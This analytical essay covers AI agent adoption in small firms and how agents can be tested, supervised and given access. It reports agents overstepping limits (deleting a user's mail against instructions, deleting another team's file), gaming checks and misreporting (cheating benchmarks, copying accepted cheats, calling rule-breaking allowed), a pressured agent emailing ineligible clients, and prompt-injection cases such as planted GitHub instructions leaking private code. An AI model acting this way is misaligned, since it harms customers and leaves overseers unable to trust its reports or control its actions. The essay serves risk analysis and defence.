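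Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributed the gap to the Bureau's old survey wording, which it argued hid much of what firms were doing. The jump in the Bureau's figure after November 2025 bears that out, but the new wording closed only a small part of the gap. Ramp's figure is still more than twice the Bureau's, even though payment data miss free tools and AI features inside other software, as the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes. Perhaps firms that buy Ramp's software are quicker to buy software in general. Ramp's threshold is also low, since one employee's subscription on a company card is enough for a firm to count as using AI.

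British figures vary just as widely. *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK's technology ministry, used 3,500 telephone interviews conducted between February and May 2025. According to Technopolis Group, which helped to carry it out, 16% of businesses used AI and 80% had no plans to. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption* reports on a later study with the British Chambers of Commerce, in which half of small and medium-sized firms used AI. Some of that difference is probably real growth, as the Office for National Statistics found that use among firms with ten or more employees almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026. But the later study's sample may also explain some of it, because firms in a business network that offers AI training are hardly typical.

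The Census figure is the most useful of these for the threat model because it gives a small wholesaler the same weight as a bank. It is best read as an upper limit on the share of firms that knowingly use agents.

### From trials to regular use

The most detailed figures on agents come from McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI. Its survey defined agents as systems built on foundation models that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps on their own. Respondents said whether their organisations were experimenting with, piloting or scaling agents. Experimenting and piloting are both trials, and scaling is the closest to regular use.

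Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share was 22%, essentially unchanged. This group includes businesses like the wholesaler, but it could also include a supermarket chain with thousands of staff. Organisations were scaling agents most often in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, where staff are more likely than an office manager to understand what an agent is doing.

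These figures suggest that roughly 6% of American businesses with employees are scaling agents. If nearly nine in ten of the smaller organisations use AI and 22% are scaling agents, about a quarter of the AI users have reached that stage. A quarter of the Census Bureau's 24.6% is about 6%. The true share may well be lower, since most American firms are much smaller than those McKinsey surveyed. It could also be higher, because some owners may not know that their accounting software now includes an agent.

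The earlier British survey suggests a figure towards the low end. Technopolis Group reports that among firms using AI in the spring of 2025, agents were the least used of the technologies it asked about, while 85% used tools that process or generate text. That was 18 months ago, before many of the products now on sale were available.

If agents worked around the clock without supervision, businesses would use AI about as much at weekends as on weekdays. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) tested this by counting tokens in Ramp's data. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process and that developers charge for. If use were spread evenly across the week, 14.3% of tokens would be used on Sundays. The actual share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens concludes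 that employees still start and supervise most business use of AI during working hours.

The data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. An agent that answers customers is busy when they are, so the wholesaler's agent would follow the working week even if nobody checked its replies. Sunday use can also grow while its share of the total falls. If total use had tripled while Sunday's share fell from 9.8% to 6.3%, Sunday use would still have nearly doubled. Stevens's figures are good evidence that all-night "software factories" are rare among Ramp's customers, but they can't show whether a person checked the work that agents did on weekdays.

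There are some signs that AI is moving into the kind of work the wholesaler has in mind. Kharazian reports that customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June, possibly because of customer service chatbots. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%. But spending is so concentrated that a few large buyers could have produced much of the change. In Kharazian's analysis, 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, and most of them are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, which would come to about $650 a month for the wholesaler.

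There is almost no data on how many businesses give agents write access. A firm whose agent drafts replies for a clerk to send and a firm whose agent issues refunds by itself would both tell McKinsey that they were scaling agents. A better survey question would be whether any AI system at the business can change a record, make a payment or send a message to an outsider before a person has approved it. Vendors could answer part of this from their own logs. Microsoft, for example, could count the customers that have activated its sales agent and the mailboxes they have connected.

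### Personal agents at work

All of these sources are likely to miss agents that employees use at work on their own accounts. If a clerk connects a personal AI assistant to the orders mailbox and pays for it privately, the payment won't appear in Ramp's data. The owner may not know about the assistant and so answer no on the Census Bureau's questionnaire.

Employees already use AI in firms that have not adopted it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the winter of 2025–26, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some firms had also adopted AI without any worker using it for a task. Household surveys find more use than these figures suggest. Allen reports that about 41% of the American workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025, and that use had grown faster in the latest quarter than in any before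 it.

Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, because executives now report such high rates of use. That is a fair point about chatbots, but agents are newer, and consumer versions that work continuously are newer still. OpenAI extended its dots to ordinary subscribers only this month, too late for any of these surveys to show the effect.

Kharazian thinks that consumer agents lead to business sales. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, up 2.2 points from September. He attributes part of the increase to Grokbot, the company's popular consumer agent, but he also credits its coding product and offers no data that would separate the two. His idea is still plausible, because a low-cost agent that already manages someone's private email needs only one more permission to manage their work mailbox. The agent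 may have been working there for months by the time the firm pays for a business account.

### If adoption kept its present pace

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly among the first users, fastest around the halfway point and slowly again among the last. The usual formula, the logistic curve, assumes that the odds of adoption (the share of firms that have adopted divided by the share that have not) grow by a constant percentage each year. The natural logarithm of the odds then rises in a straight line, so two observations are enough to draw it.

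Kent Applied's table gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025 and 24.6% for early October 2026. The odds were 0.173 ÷ 0.827, or 0.209, on the first date and 0.246 ÷ 0.754, or 0.326, on the second. Their natural logarithm rose from −1.56 to −1.12, an increase of 0.44 in 46 weeks (0.88 of a year), or 0.50 a year. At that rate, the odds grew by about 65% a year.

When half of all firms use AI, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero. If the logarithm rises from −1.12 by 0.50 a year, it will reach zero in about 2.2 years, around the end of 2028. When 80% of firms use AI, the odds are 4 and the logarithm is 1.39. At the same rate, it will reach that level in about five years, in the autumn of 2031.

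Small changes in the assumptions move these dates by years. Growth was much faster after early May 2026 than before. The formula also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. If 40% of firms never do, adoption levels off at 60%.

| Assumption | Yearly rise in the logarithm | Half of firms | 80% of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of November 2025 to October 2026 | 0.50 | End of 2028 | Autumn 2031 |
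| Pace of November 2025 to early May 2026 | 0.32 | Spring 2030 | Summer 2034 |
| Pace of early May to October 2026 | 0.71 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Whole period, with a ceiling of 60% | 0.61 | End of 2029 | Never |

All of this concerns any use of AI, even drafting a single email. The use of agents could follow a very different curve, and McKinsey's figures already show different trends for large and smaller organisations. The share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. A logistic curve through those two points would pass 50% at about the end of 2026. Among smaller organisations the share barely changed, so the same method projects almost no growth.

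Neither projection is worth much on its own, because the logistic curve suits a technology that firms adopt one by one, as they hear about it and decide they want it. But when a vendor turns on an agent in software that firms already own, the number of firms with one can jump in a day. Falling prices could also make agents affordable for firms that had held back. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), an update on August's spending, reports that the average price of a million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak.

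Agent use can also fall. A firm that drafts letters with AI is unlikely to stop, but it can switch off an agent after one expensive mistake, and an insurer or a large customer might insist that it does. About one in ten of McKinsey's respondents said that costs had already limited their organisation's use of agents.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that firms' survey answers implied 22% would use it within six months. The share reached 21.7% at the end of June and 21.8% in late July. Bonney and colleagues later gave the forecast as about 22% by the autumn, which was slightly too low, since the share in early October was 24.6%. Allen found a similar match between predicted and actual use in the first half of 2025, under the survey's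 old wording.

Firms' forecasts were not always so accurate. TechInformed describes research in which adoption was at first lower than firms expected, then higher, until the two converged in late 2025. The researchers suggest that firms were learning to judge where AI would be useful, but want data from a longer period before they are sure. The total can also be accurate when individual firms' forecasts are wrong, because a business that planned to start using AI but didn't cancels out one that started without having planned to.

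Predictions about the effects of AI have been much less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, according to Tinkoff and colleagues, and 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. Managers seem to know whether they are about to start using AI but to overestimate how soon it will change how their firm works. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deploying a technology and reorganising around it. Their argument that AI risk will develop slowly and be manageable partly depends on that distinction.

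One vendor's prediction also went further than the evidence supports. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, published when the company relaunched its index in June 2026, described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses were paying for it. Some of the others may have been using free tools, but the paying share rose by only about one percentage point that month. At that rate, it would take more than three and a half years to reach 100%.

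In 2025 Gartner, a research firm that advises buyers of business technology, made two widely quoted forecasts about agents. In one, it expected 40% of business applications to include agents by the end of 2026. This forecast is about products, so Business Central counts towards it even if a customer has never set up the agent. The end of 2026 is a few weeks away, and there is no agreed list of business applications to check the figure against. Even if the forecast is right, the share of firms that regularly use an agent could be far smaller, as McKinsey's figure of 22% for organisations below $1 billion suggests.

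Gartner also expected firms to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. That forecast has a year to run, and it will be hard to check because firms seldom announce that they have dropped a pilot. McKinsey's flat figure for smaller organisations could mean that new projects replaced many cancelled ones, or that little changed that year. The two forecasts are compatible, because software companies can keep adding agents to their products while many customers abandon their own projects.

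The capacity to run agents is growing far faster than the number of firms that use AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimated in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and it expects the pace to slow. The share of American firms using AI grew about 1.4-fold between November 2025 and October 2026. Much of the new capacity could go to the few companies that already do most of the spending, but ordinary firms will still have plenty, because an agent that corrects three invoices a day needs very little computing power.

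## Whether ordinary firms can test and supervise their agents

Most firms will run short of people to check an agent's work long before they run short of computing power. The wholesaler might first give its agent 100 old customer emails and compare the results with what the staff did at the time. If all 100 are right, the office manager may well decide that the agent works, but a short calculation shows how much doubt remains.

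### What a clean test can show

Suppose the agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and a failure on one task makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would have no failures.

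After 100 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%. An agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day, counting each email, lookup and change separately, could pass this test and still fail 30 times a day. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7%. The last column of the table assumes that a person needs two minutes to check each trial.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures at 1,000 tasks a day | Time to check the trials |
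|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 a day | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 a day | 33 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days | 1,000 hours |

A thousand hours is about six months of one person's full-time work, and the resulting bound applies to only one combination of model, instructions and tools. If the vendor replaces the model, the new agent may well be better, but the firm would have to start counting again to find out.

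The trials also have to resemble the real work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she agreed. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software seems to have dropped her instruction when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

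Different users can have the same effect as a larger inbox. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine. After some improvements, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, but it lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. The wholesaler's old emails contain nothing from a customer who has discovered that the agent gives refunds easily. A failure rate means little with such a customer, because they can repeat whatever worked.

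Checking a random sample of live work avoids part of this problem. If the office manager checks 20 tasks a day, which takes 40 minutes, three working weeks will produce 300 results. If all 300 are correct, the failure rate on current work is probably below 1%. The manager can restart the count whenever the vendor changes something. A firm with no testers can do this, but it won't find a disastrous error that happens once in 10,000 tasks, and the method works only if the reviewer can recognise an error by looking at one task.

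### A simulated firm of 38 people

In some failures, every item looks correct. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), by Voroshilov of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, simulates an asset manager with 38 staff, a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month and nobody in charge of security. The firm's agent could search 415 invented contact records, look up portfolios, open documents and send email. Its job was to send quarterly performance figures only to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the data for the main comparison, 14 people met all three conditions.

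Voroshilov wrote two versions of the agent's instructions. One listed the three conditions in a single sentence. The other described the agent only as helping the team with client communications and quarterly reporting, which Voroshilov takes to be how small firms usually describe such a job. Whenever the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that the number of recipients was too low, up to six times. The manager never named an ineligible group or lifted a condition. In the most forceful message, the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day". If the agent asked whom to include, it got a brush-off such as "Use your judgement, you've got the data in front of you."

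Each version ran 15 times with all six of the manager's complaints. The agent contacted ineligible people in four runs when its instructions stated the conditions and in 13 when they did not. If stating the conditions made no difference, a gap that wide would appear by chance about once in 400 experiments. The number of complaints seems to have mattered less. When the conditions were stated, the agent made the same mistake in two of 15 runs with three complaints, compared with four of 15 with six.

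In the worst run the agent emailed 220 people, at least 206 of whom were ineligible. There was no demonstrable consent for 131 of them, and using personal data for marketing without consent can bring up to three years in prison in Hong Kong. (The paper's abstract says that 94% of the recipients lacked consent, but that is the share who were ineligible for any reason. The share without consent was 60%.)

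The model could apply the rules. When its instructions contained the conditions, it often gave good reasons for leaving doubtful contacts off the list, and in one run it cited a privacy law that nobody had mentioned. But in every pressured run it made at least one search that dropped a condition, and these searches returned up to 213 ineligible contacts. It usually sent those contacts nothing, so someone who checked only the sent mail would have seen a problem in four runs and overlooked the near misses in the other 11.

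Reading each email before it went out would not have helped much. The emails gave the correct return, compared it with the correct benchmark and closed politely. The only error was in who received them, and a reviewer could discover that only by checking the recipients against the client records. Hong Kong's securities regulator requires a person to review AI output in high-risk uses, but a conscientious reviewer could have approved all 220 messages. The wholesaler could have the same problem if a sales manager kept asking for more orders and the agent began offering trade discounts to customers who did not qualify, because those quotes would look like any others.

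Which rule the agent broke depended on the firm's records. In the main data set, the agent ignored investor status, which raised the pool from 14 people to 94, but still respected consent. In another set, where ignoring investor status would have added only 11 people and ignoring consent 132, it ignored consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent dropped whichever condition would add the most people when ignored. That does not quite fit the main data set, where ignoring consent would have produced a larger pool of 140 people. Perhaps the agent ignored consent only when ignoring investor status would add very few people. On either explanation, two firms with the same agent and the same instructions could break different laws, and a vendor's tests would not reveal which.

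### Four inexpensive controls

Voroshilov then gave the agent with the vague job description four controls. The first repeated the firm's purpose and conditions in every turn of the agent's loop, so that they could not drop out as Yue's instruction apparently did. The second limited access by making the search tool return only contacts who met those conditions. The third logged what the agent was authorised to do at each step alongside what it did. The fourth checked each email before it was sent and blocked any ineligible recipient.

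With all four controls in place, the agent contacted no ineligible people in 15 runs and reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of them. It finished in about 20 steps, compared with as many as 127 without the controls. When Voroshilov removed the limit on searches, the agent collected ineligible contacts in 11 of 15 runs but did not try to email them. With only the log and the final check, it tried to email ineligible people between two and 12 times per run. The check blocked every attempt, but in two runs the agent emailed no one.

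Voroshilov describes each control as sufficient by itself, but the tests don't show this. No run used the search limit alone, written conditions had already failed in four of 15 runs, and the log did not change the agent's behaviour. The log lets a firm prove afterwards what its agent did, though, which a regulated business may value more than the other controls. The 3/n rule also applies here, but the exact formula is better for so few trials. By that formula, a breach rate of up to 18% is still plausible after 15 runs with no breaches.

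None of the controls requires a security engineer, but someone has to turn the firm's rules into a filter and keep the records clean enough for the filter to work. Even when the manager did not pressure the agent, about 10% of its recipients had duplicate records that contradicted each other, so the firm could not prove they were eligible. Many small firms have customer lists with the same problem.

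The experiment has serious limits, most of which Voroshilov acknowledges. Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance, and designed the controls, wrote the manager's messages and judged the breaches alone. The data were synthetic, and almost every run used one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Two runs with OpenAI's older GPT-4o went wrong in the same way but hit a step limit, and nobody tested the controls on that model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this failure can happen, but it can't reliably show how often.

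Voroshilov's work also shows how difficult it is to build a fair test. The simulated tools at first gave wrong results without any error message. If the agent misspelled a field name, the search returned the whole database as if those were the filtered results. Another fault hid ineligible contacts from the agent, which made it look safer than it was. Voroshilov threw out 51 runs before the tools worked properly. An office manager testing an agent on a copy of the accounts would be unlikely to look for such faults.

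### Whether the model or the set-up matters more

Voroshilov argues that a small firm gains more by writing down its limits than by looking for a safer model. The experiment can't settle this because it varied the instructions but barely varied the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares models instead. One of its tests runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and measures how often each cheats on ordinary tasks.

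According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

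Models sold under the same brand can cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan measured rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so a wholesaler learns very little about how often its agent will cheat if the integrator says only that the agent "runs on Gemini".

The gap in misbehaviour between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's test was 62 percentage points, almost equal to the 60-point gap between Voroshilov's two sets of instructions. Measured as a ratio, the model matters far more. Gray Swan's worst model cheated 78 times as often as its best, while Voroshilov's vague instructions only roughly tripled the number of bad runs. Both comparisons are rough, because they set the extremes of 20 models against just two sets of instructions and the tests count different kinds of misbehaviour.

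Studies that change the set-up for several models at once are more useful. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. It found that simple changes that closed off shortcuts reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without making the agents worse at their tasks. Those figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. It also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a good score on easy work may not carry over to a firm's difficult cases.

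What an agent has recently read can matter even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

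These agents shared work that had to pass automatic checks, and nobody has repeated the experiments with invoices. But the wholesaler's agent may well read notes on how it handled earlier complaints. If one of those notes records an improper refund, Vaid's results suggest deleting it, because marking it as a mistake may not be enough.

Differences between models can also be smaller on other tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking tasks and counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. Each model had only 475 runs, so the gaps between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

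Some evidence suggests that written limits on agents are unreliable. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their written reasoning. SmarterArticles describes an October study at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities in which agents exceeded the authority their users gave them in 19.2% of runs. These findings are a reason to have ordinary software check an agent's messages before they go out, because that check works whatever the model does.

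A firm that can choose its model should avoid the ones at the bottom of Gray Swan's list, because a paragraph of instructions is unlikely to make up for a model that cheats in half its runs. Among the better models, the firm should probably put more effort into the set-up than into the choice of model. Firms with a ready-made agent such as Microsoft's have little control over the model or the set-up. The wholesaler has more say through its integrator, and could ask for a written purpose and a pre-send check at little extra cost.

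### How people supervise agents in practice

The best data on daily supervision come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

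Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise agents differently rather than less. Newcomers approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while more experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues that regulators should ask whether people can intervene when it matters, rather than require a person to approve every action.

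This is plausible for programmers, but the data are not conclusive. Anthropic compared people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have been more trusting from the start. Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of oversight. In Anthropic's classification, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

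The argument is weaker for the wholesaler. A programmer who interrupts an agent is usually sitting in front of it and can run the code to see whether it works, whereas the wholesaler's agent replies to customers while the office manager is doing the payroll. Anthropic acknowledges in its study that the change in supervision may be slower, or take another form, where checking a result needs as much expertise as producing it. Software accounted for nearly half of agent actions on its public service, and customer service, sales and finance for no more than a few per cent each. The wholesaler's agent emails customers all day, which is the study's example of an irreversible action, but only 0.8% of the actions in the study appeared irreversible.

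Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic reasonably treats this as a form of oversight, but its value depends on who answers. Voroshilov's agent also asked questions, and the simulated manager told it to use its judgement.

### Approval fatigue

People asked to approve each action soon stop reading the requests, which undermines what seems a safer approach than relying on interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue. In a later Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, reported in August, researchers replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked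 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had a stake in this result because it sells the product and wanted to make the automated check its default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and an office manager who will have to apologise to the customer might read more carefully. But a lack of personal stake doesn't easily explain the decline within a session, so someone who approves invoice changes all afternoon may show the same decline.

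More encouragingly, the same announcement reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, although they approve nearly all requests for single actions. People seem to read when they have one decision to make and its consequences are clear. The wholesaler might do better to have the office manager approve a daily list of proposed corrections, with the amounts and customers side by side, than to send a pop-up for each one. A list would also have exposed the fault in Voroshilov's experiment, because the person reviewing it could have counted the recipients.

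Automated checks are spreading beyond programmers. Anthropic announced on 22 October that its check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans the following week. The supporting data are all about coding. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. It could well stop an agent from deleting the customer list, but it would probably let the agent bill a customer for twelve cases after delivering ten, because that is a reversible change inside the firm's own accounts.

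Closer attention may not be enough when the agent offers an opinion. In the randomised trial behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Anthropic randomly chose which of the reasonable options the agent would favour, so the agent's preference was no evidence of which option was better. The analysts went along with it 86% of the time. They were specialists in the task, and an office manager deciding whether to refund a disputed delivery has at least as much reason to accept the agent's recommendation.

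The amount of output also makes agents hard to supervise. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises Anthropic's October study of its own workforce. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything those agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week. An office manager with other duties can't read all of the agents' output if the company that makes them can't.

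The office manager also can't save time by asking the agent whether it followed the rules. The AI Security Institute put this question to models it had tested for cheating. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often a model mentioned the action but presented it as allowed, possibly because it had misunderstood the rules. An agent that offered an unauthorised discount might likewise report it as good customer service. A log from the surrounding software is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did.

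All this supports a moderate version of the normal-technology view. A small firm can supervise an agent that does narrow, repetitive work if it writes down the limits, enforces them with software, and uses its limited attention to review samples and lists. But many products by default have a person click through requests one at a time, which is close to the worst use of that attention, and few firms have anyone who would know to change the default.

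### Agents that nobody has registered

The controls described so far work only if the firm knows it has an agent, but the Okta survey found that employees often use AI without approval. If the wholesaler's clerk has connected a personal assistant to the orders mailbox, the assistant's work won't appear in the sample of tasks that the office manager checks or in the integrator's log. Even if the firm has shown that its official agent fails at most 1% of the time, it won't know how often the clerk's assistant fails.

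An unregistered agent is also likely to have the kind of instructions that failed in 13 of Voroshilov's 15 runs. A clerk who wants help with a crowded mailbox will probably type something like "help me answer customers", and has no reason to add the firm's rules on discounts or marketing consent, which the clerk may know and apply without thinking. Voroshilov's framework includes a fifth control, an inventory of every agent in use, but a simulation of a single agent could not test it.

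For a firm of 40 people, the inventory could be a single page that lists each agent's purpose, the person responsible for it, the systems it uses and the actions it may take without approval. The statement of purpose can also go into the agent's instructions. Getting people to report the agents they use is harder. A clerk whose agent saves an hour a day has little reason to mention it if the likely response is a ban, so an owner who offers to approve reasonable uses will probably learn more than one who threatens discipline. If the clerk says nothing, the firm may first hear of the agent from a customer. If the clerk leaves before that happens, the agent may keep reading the orders mailbox without anyone at the firm knowing.

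## How agents accumulate standing permissions

The clerk's assistant can keep working after the clerk leaves because the mail provider recorded a standing permission when the clerk connected it. A standing permission stays in force until someone removes it, whether or not the current task needs it. The opposite is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task requires. Firms usually move away from least privilege gradually, through a series of convenient decisions, rather than by deliberate choice. The way business software grants access makes this easy.

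### How a firm gives an agent access

Business software accepts or refuses a request based on the permissions of the account behind it. At the wholesaler, the office manager's account can change invoices and the drivers' accounts can't. A program usually identifies its account with an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request in place of a password. The accounting package checks whether the token is genuine and what it permits, but the token doesn't show whether the office manager, an agent or a thief sent it.

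An agent often gets its token from an employee, who delegates some of their own rights to it. *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (Agarwal, 2026) describes the steps for a Google account. Once the employee approves the permissions an app requests, Google issues the app an access token and a refresh token, which the app stores on its own servers. The access token typically lasts about an hour, but the app can use the refresh token to get another without asking the employee again, so access that looks temporary can last for years. The app also avoids later login checks, such as a code on the employee's phone, because it never logs in as the employee. SecurityBrief UK reports that these connections often persist long after set-up and that central security teams mostly can't see them.

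A firm can instead give the agent a service account, which belongs to software rather than to a person. *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems* (Vakulov, 2026) describes agents acting through such accounts with access to cloud systems and code. Sharing one account among several programs saves work, but the account then needs every right that any of them needs. If the wholesaler's web shop, stock report and agent share an account, the agent can change prices in the web shop. If prices change overnight, the log shows only the shared account's name, not which program made the change.

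A connector sits between the account and the model, and presents an outside system to the agent as a list of actions with written descriptions. Many connectors follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The connector holds the token, and the model receives only the list. If the list includes both "delete invoice" and "correct invoice", the model can request either. The descriptions can also change after the firm has approved them, and by default the standard does not require fresh approval when they do. In Microsoft research from June 2026, summarised in an article on software accounts from the technology publisher O'Reilly, altered descriptions steered agents into leaking company data through approved actions.

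### Why access grows and seldom shrinks

The wholesaler's agent might collect permissions like this over its first 15 months:

| When | New task | What the task needs | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Correct small invoice errors | The invoice in dispute | Every invoice on file |
| Month 4 | Tell customers whether a payment has arrived | One customer's payments | The bank feed for all customers |
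| Month 9 | Help with a stock count | Stock levels for one week | The stock database, with no end date |
| Month 15 | Send out the Christmas price list | One mailing to customers who agreed to it | The bulk mailing tool |

The office manager had a sensible reason for each of these grants. An agent with too little access stops working and someone complains the same day, while excess access draws no complaints until something goes wrong, which may never happen. The settings screen can add to the problem by making the broadest option the easiest to choose.

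Removing access is harder because nobody can be sure what will break. Before disabling an old account, someone has to show that nothing still depends on it, according to the O'Reilly article. The person who could have explained the account may have left. The article cites an analysis in which 8% of the identities in company systems had no owner on record after their creator left. It also cites a World Economic Forum finding that 51% of organisations had no clear ownership of AI identities. In a survey of 383 security leaders, 78% had no formally adopted policy for creating or removing such identities. Entro, a security company, found that 62% of software identities in Amazon's cloud had been inactive for 90 days but still had full access.

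Agents also inherit access that people have accumulated. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports a study by Oso, which sells tools for managing agents' permissions, and Cyera Research. They analysed 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers and found that 96% went unused over 90 days. Companies often grant permissions to unblock a project and then leave them in place. Many companies give a new agent a copy of a person's permissions.

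The study measured what people did, which makes it better evidence than a questionnaire, but an unused permission may still be necessary. A 90-day window would miss permissions the wholesaler uses only for its annual stocktake or Christmas mailing. Even so, a clerk who, out of habit or discretion, never opens the payroll folder gives the firm some protection that an agent with the same permissions may not.

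Removing old permissions matters more than being cautious about any single grant. Suppose a firm gives an agent one new permission a month and removes a fraction r of the existing ones each month. The total levels off at 1/r permissions, when additions equal removals. If the firm removes 5% a month, the agent never has more than 20. If it removes none, the agent has 36 after three years and the number keeps rising, even if its daily work still needs only four.

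### How harmless permissions combine

Checking permissions one at a time can miss what they allow together. An agent that can read private data, read text from outsiders and send messages can leak that data to anyone who writes the right message. Another O'Reilly article, on agents and standing access, cites Simon Willison's name for this combination, the "lethal trifecta", and describes a demonstration by Noma Security. Noma gave an agent on the code-sharing site GitHub permission to read several code collections, some of them private, and planted instructions in a public message. The agent copied the contents of a private collection into a public comment.

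From its first day, the wholesaler's agent has been able to look up customer records, read email from strangers and send replies. A competitor could exploit this combination by posing as a new employee at a restaurant and sending an email with text designed to make the agent reply with the trade prices of every customer in the city. Each permission has an obvious purpose, so an office manager who reviewed them separately would approve them all.

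The number of such combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. Five permissions form ten possible groups of three, but ten permissions form 120. A small firm is unlikely to check all 120, but one restriction can make many of them harmless. If the agent can send email only to the address on file for a customer, and can look up only that customer's records while writing, the competitor gets nothing. Forging a restaurant's address would not help, because the reply would go to the restaurant.

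### What reach does to expected harm

The effect of wider access on risk is easiest to see as a product:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

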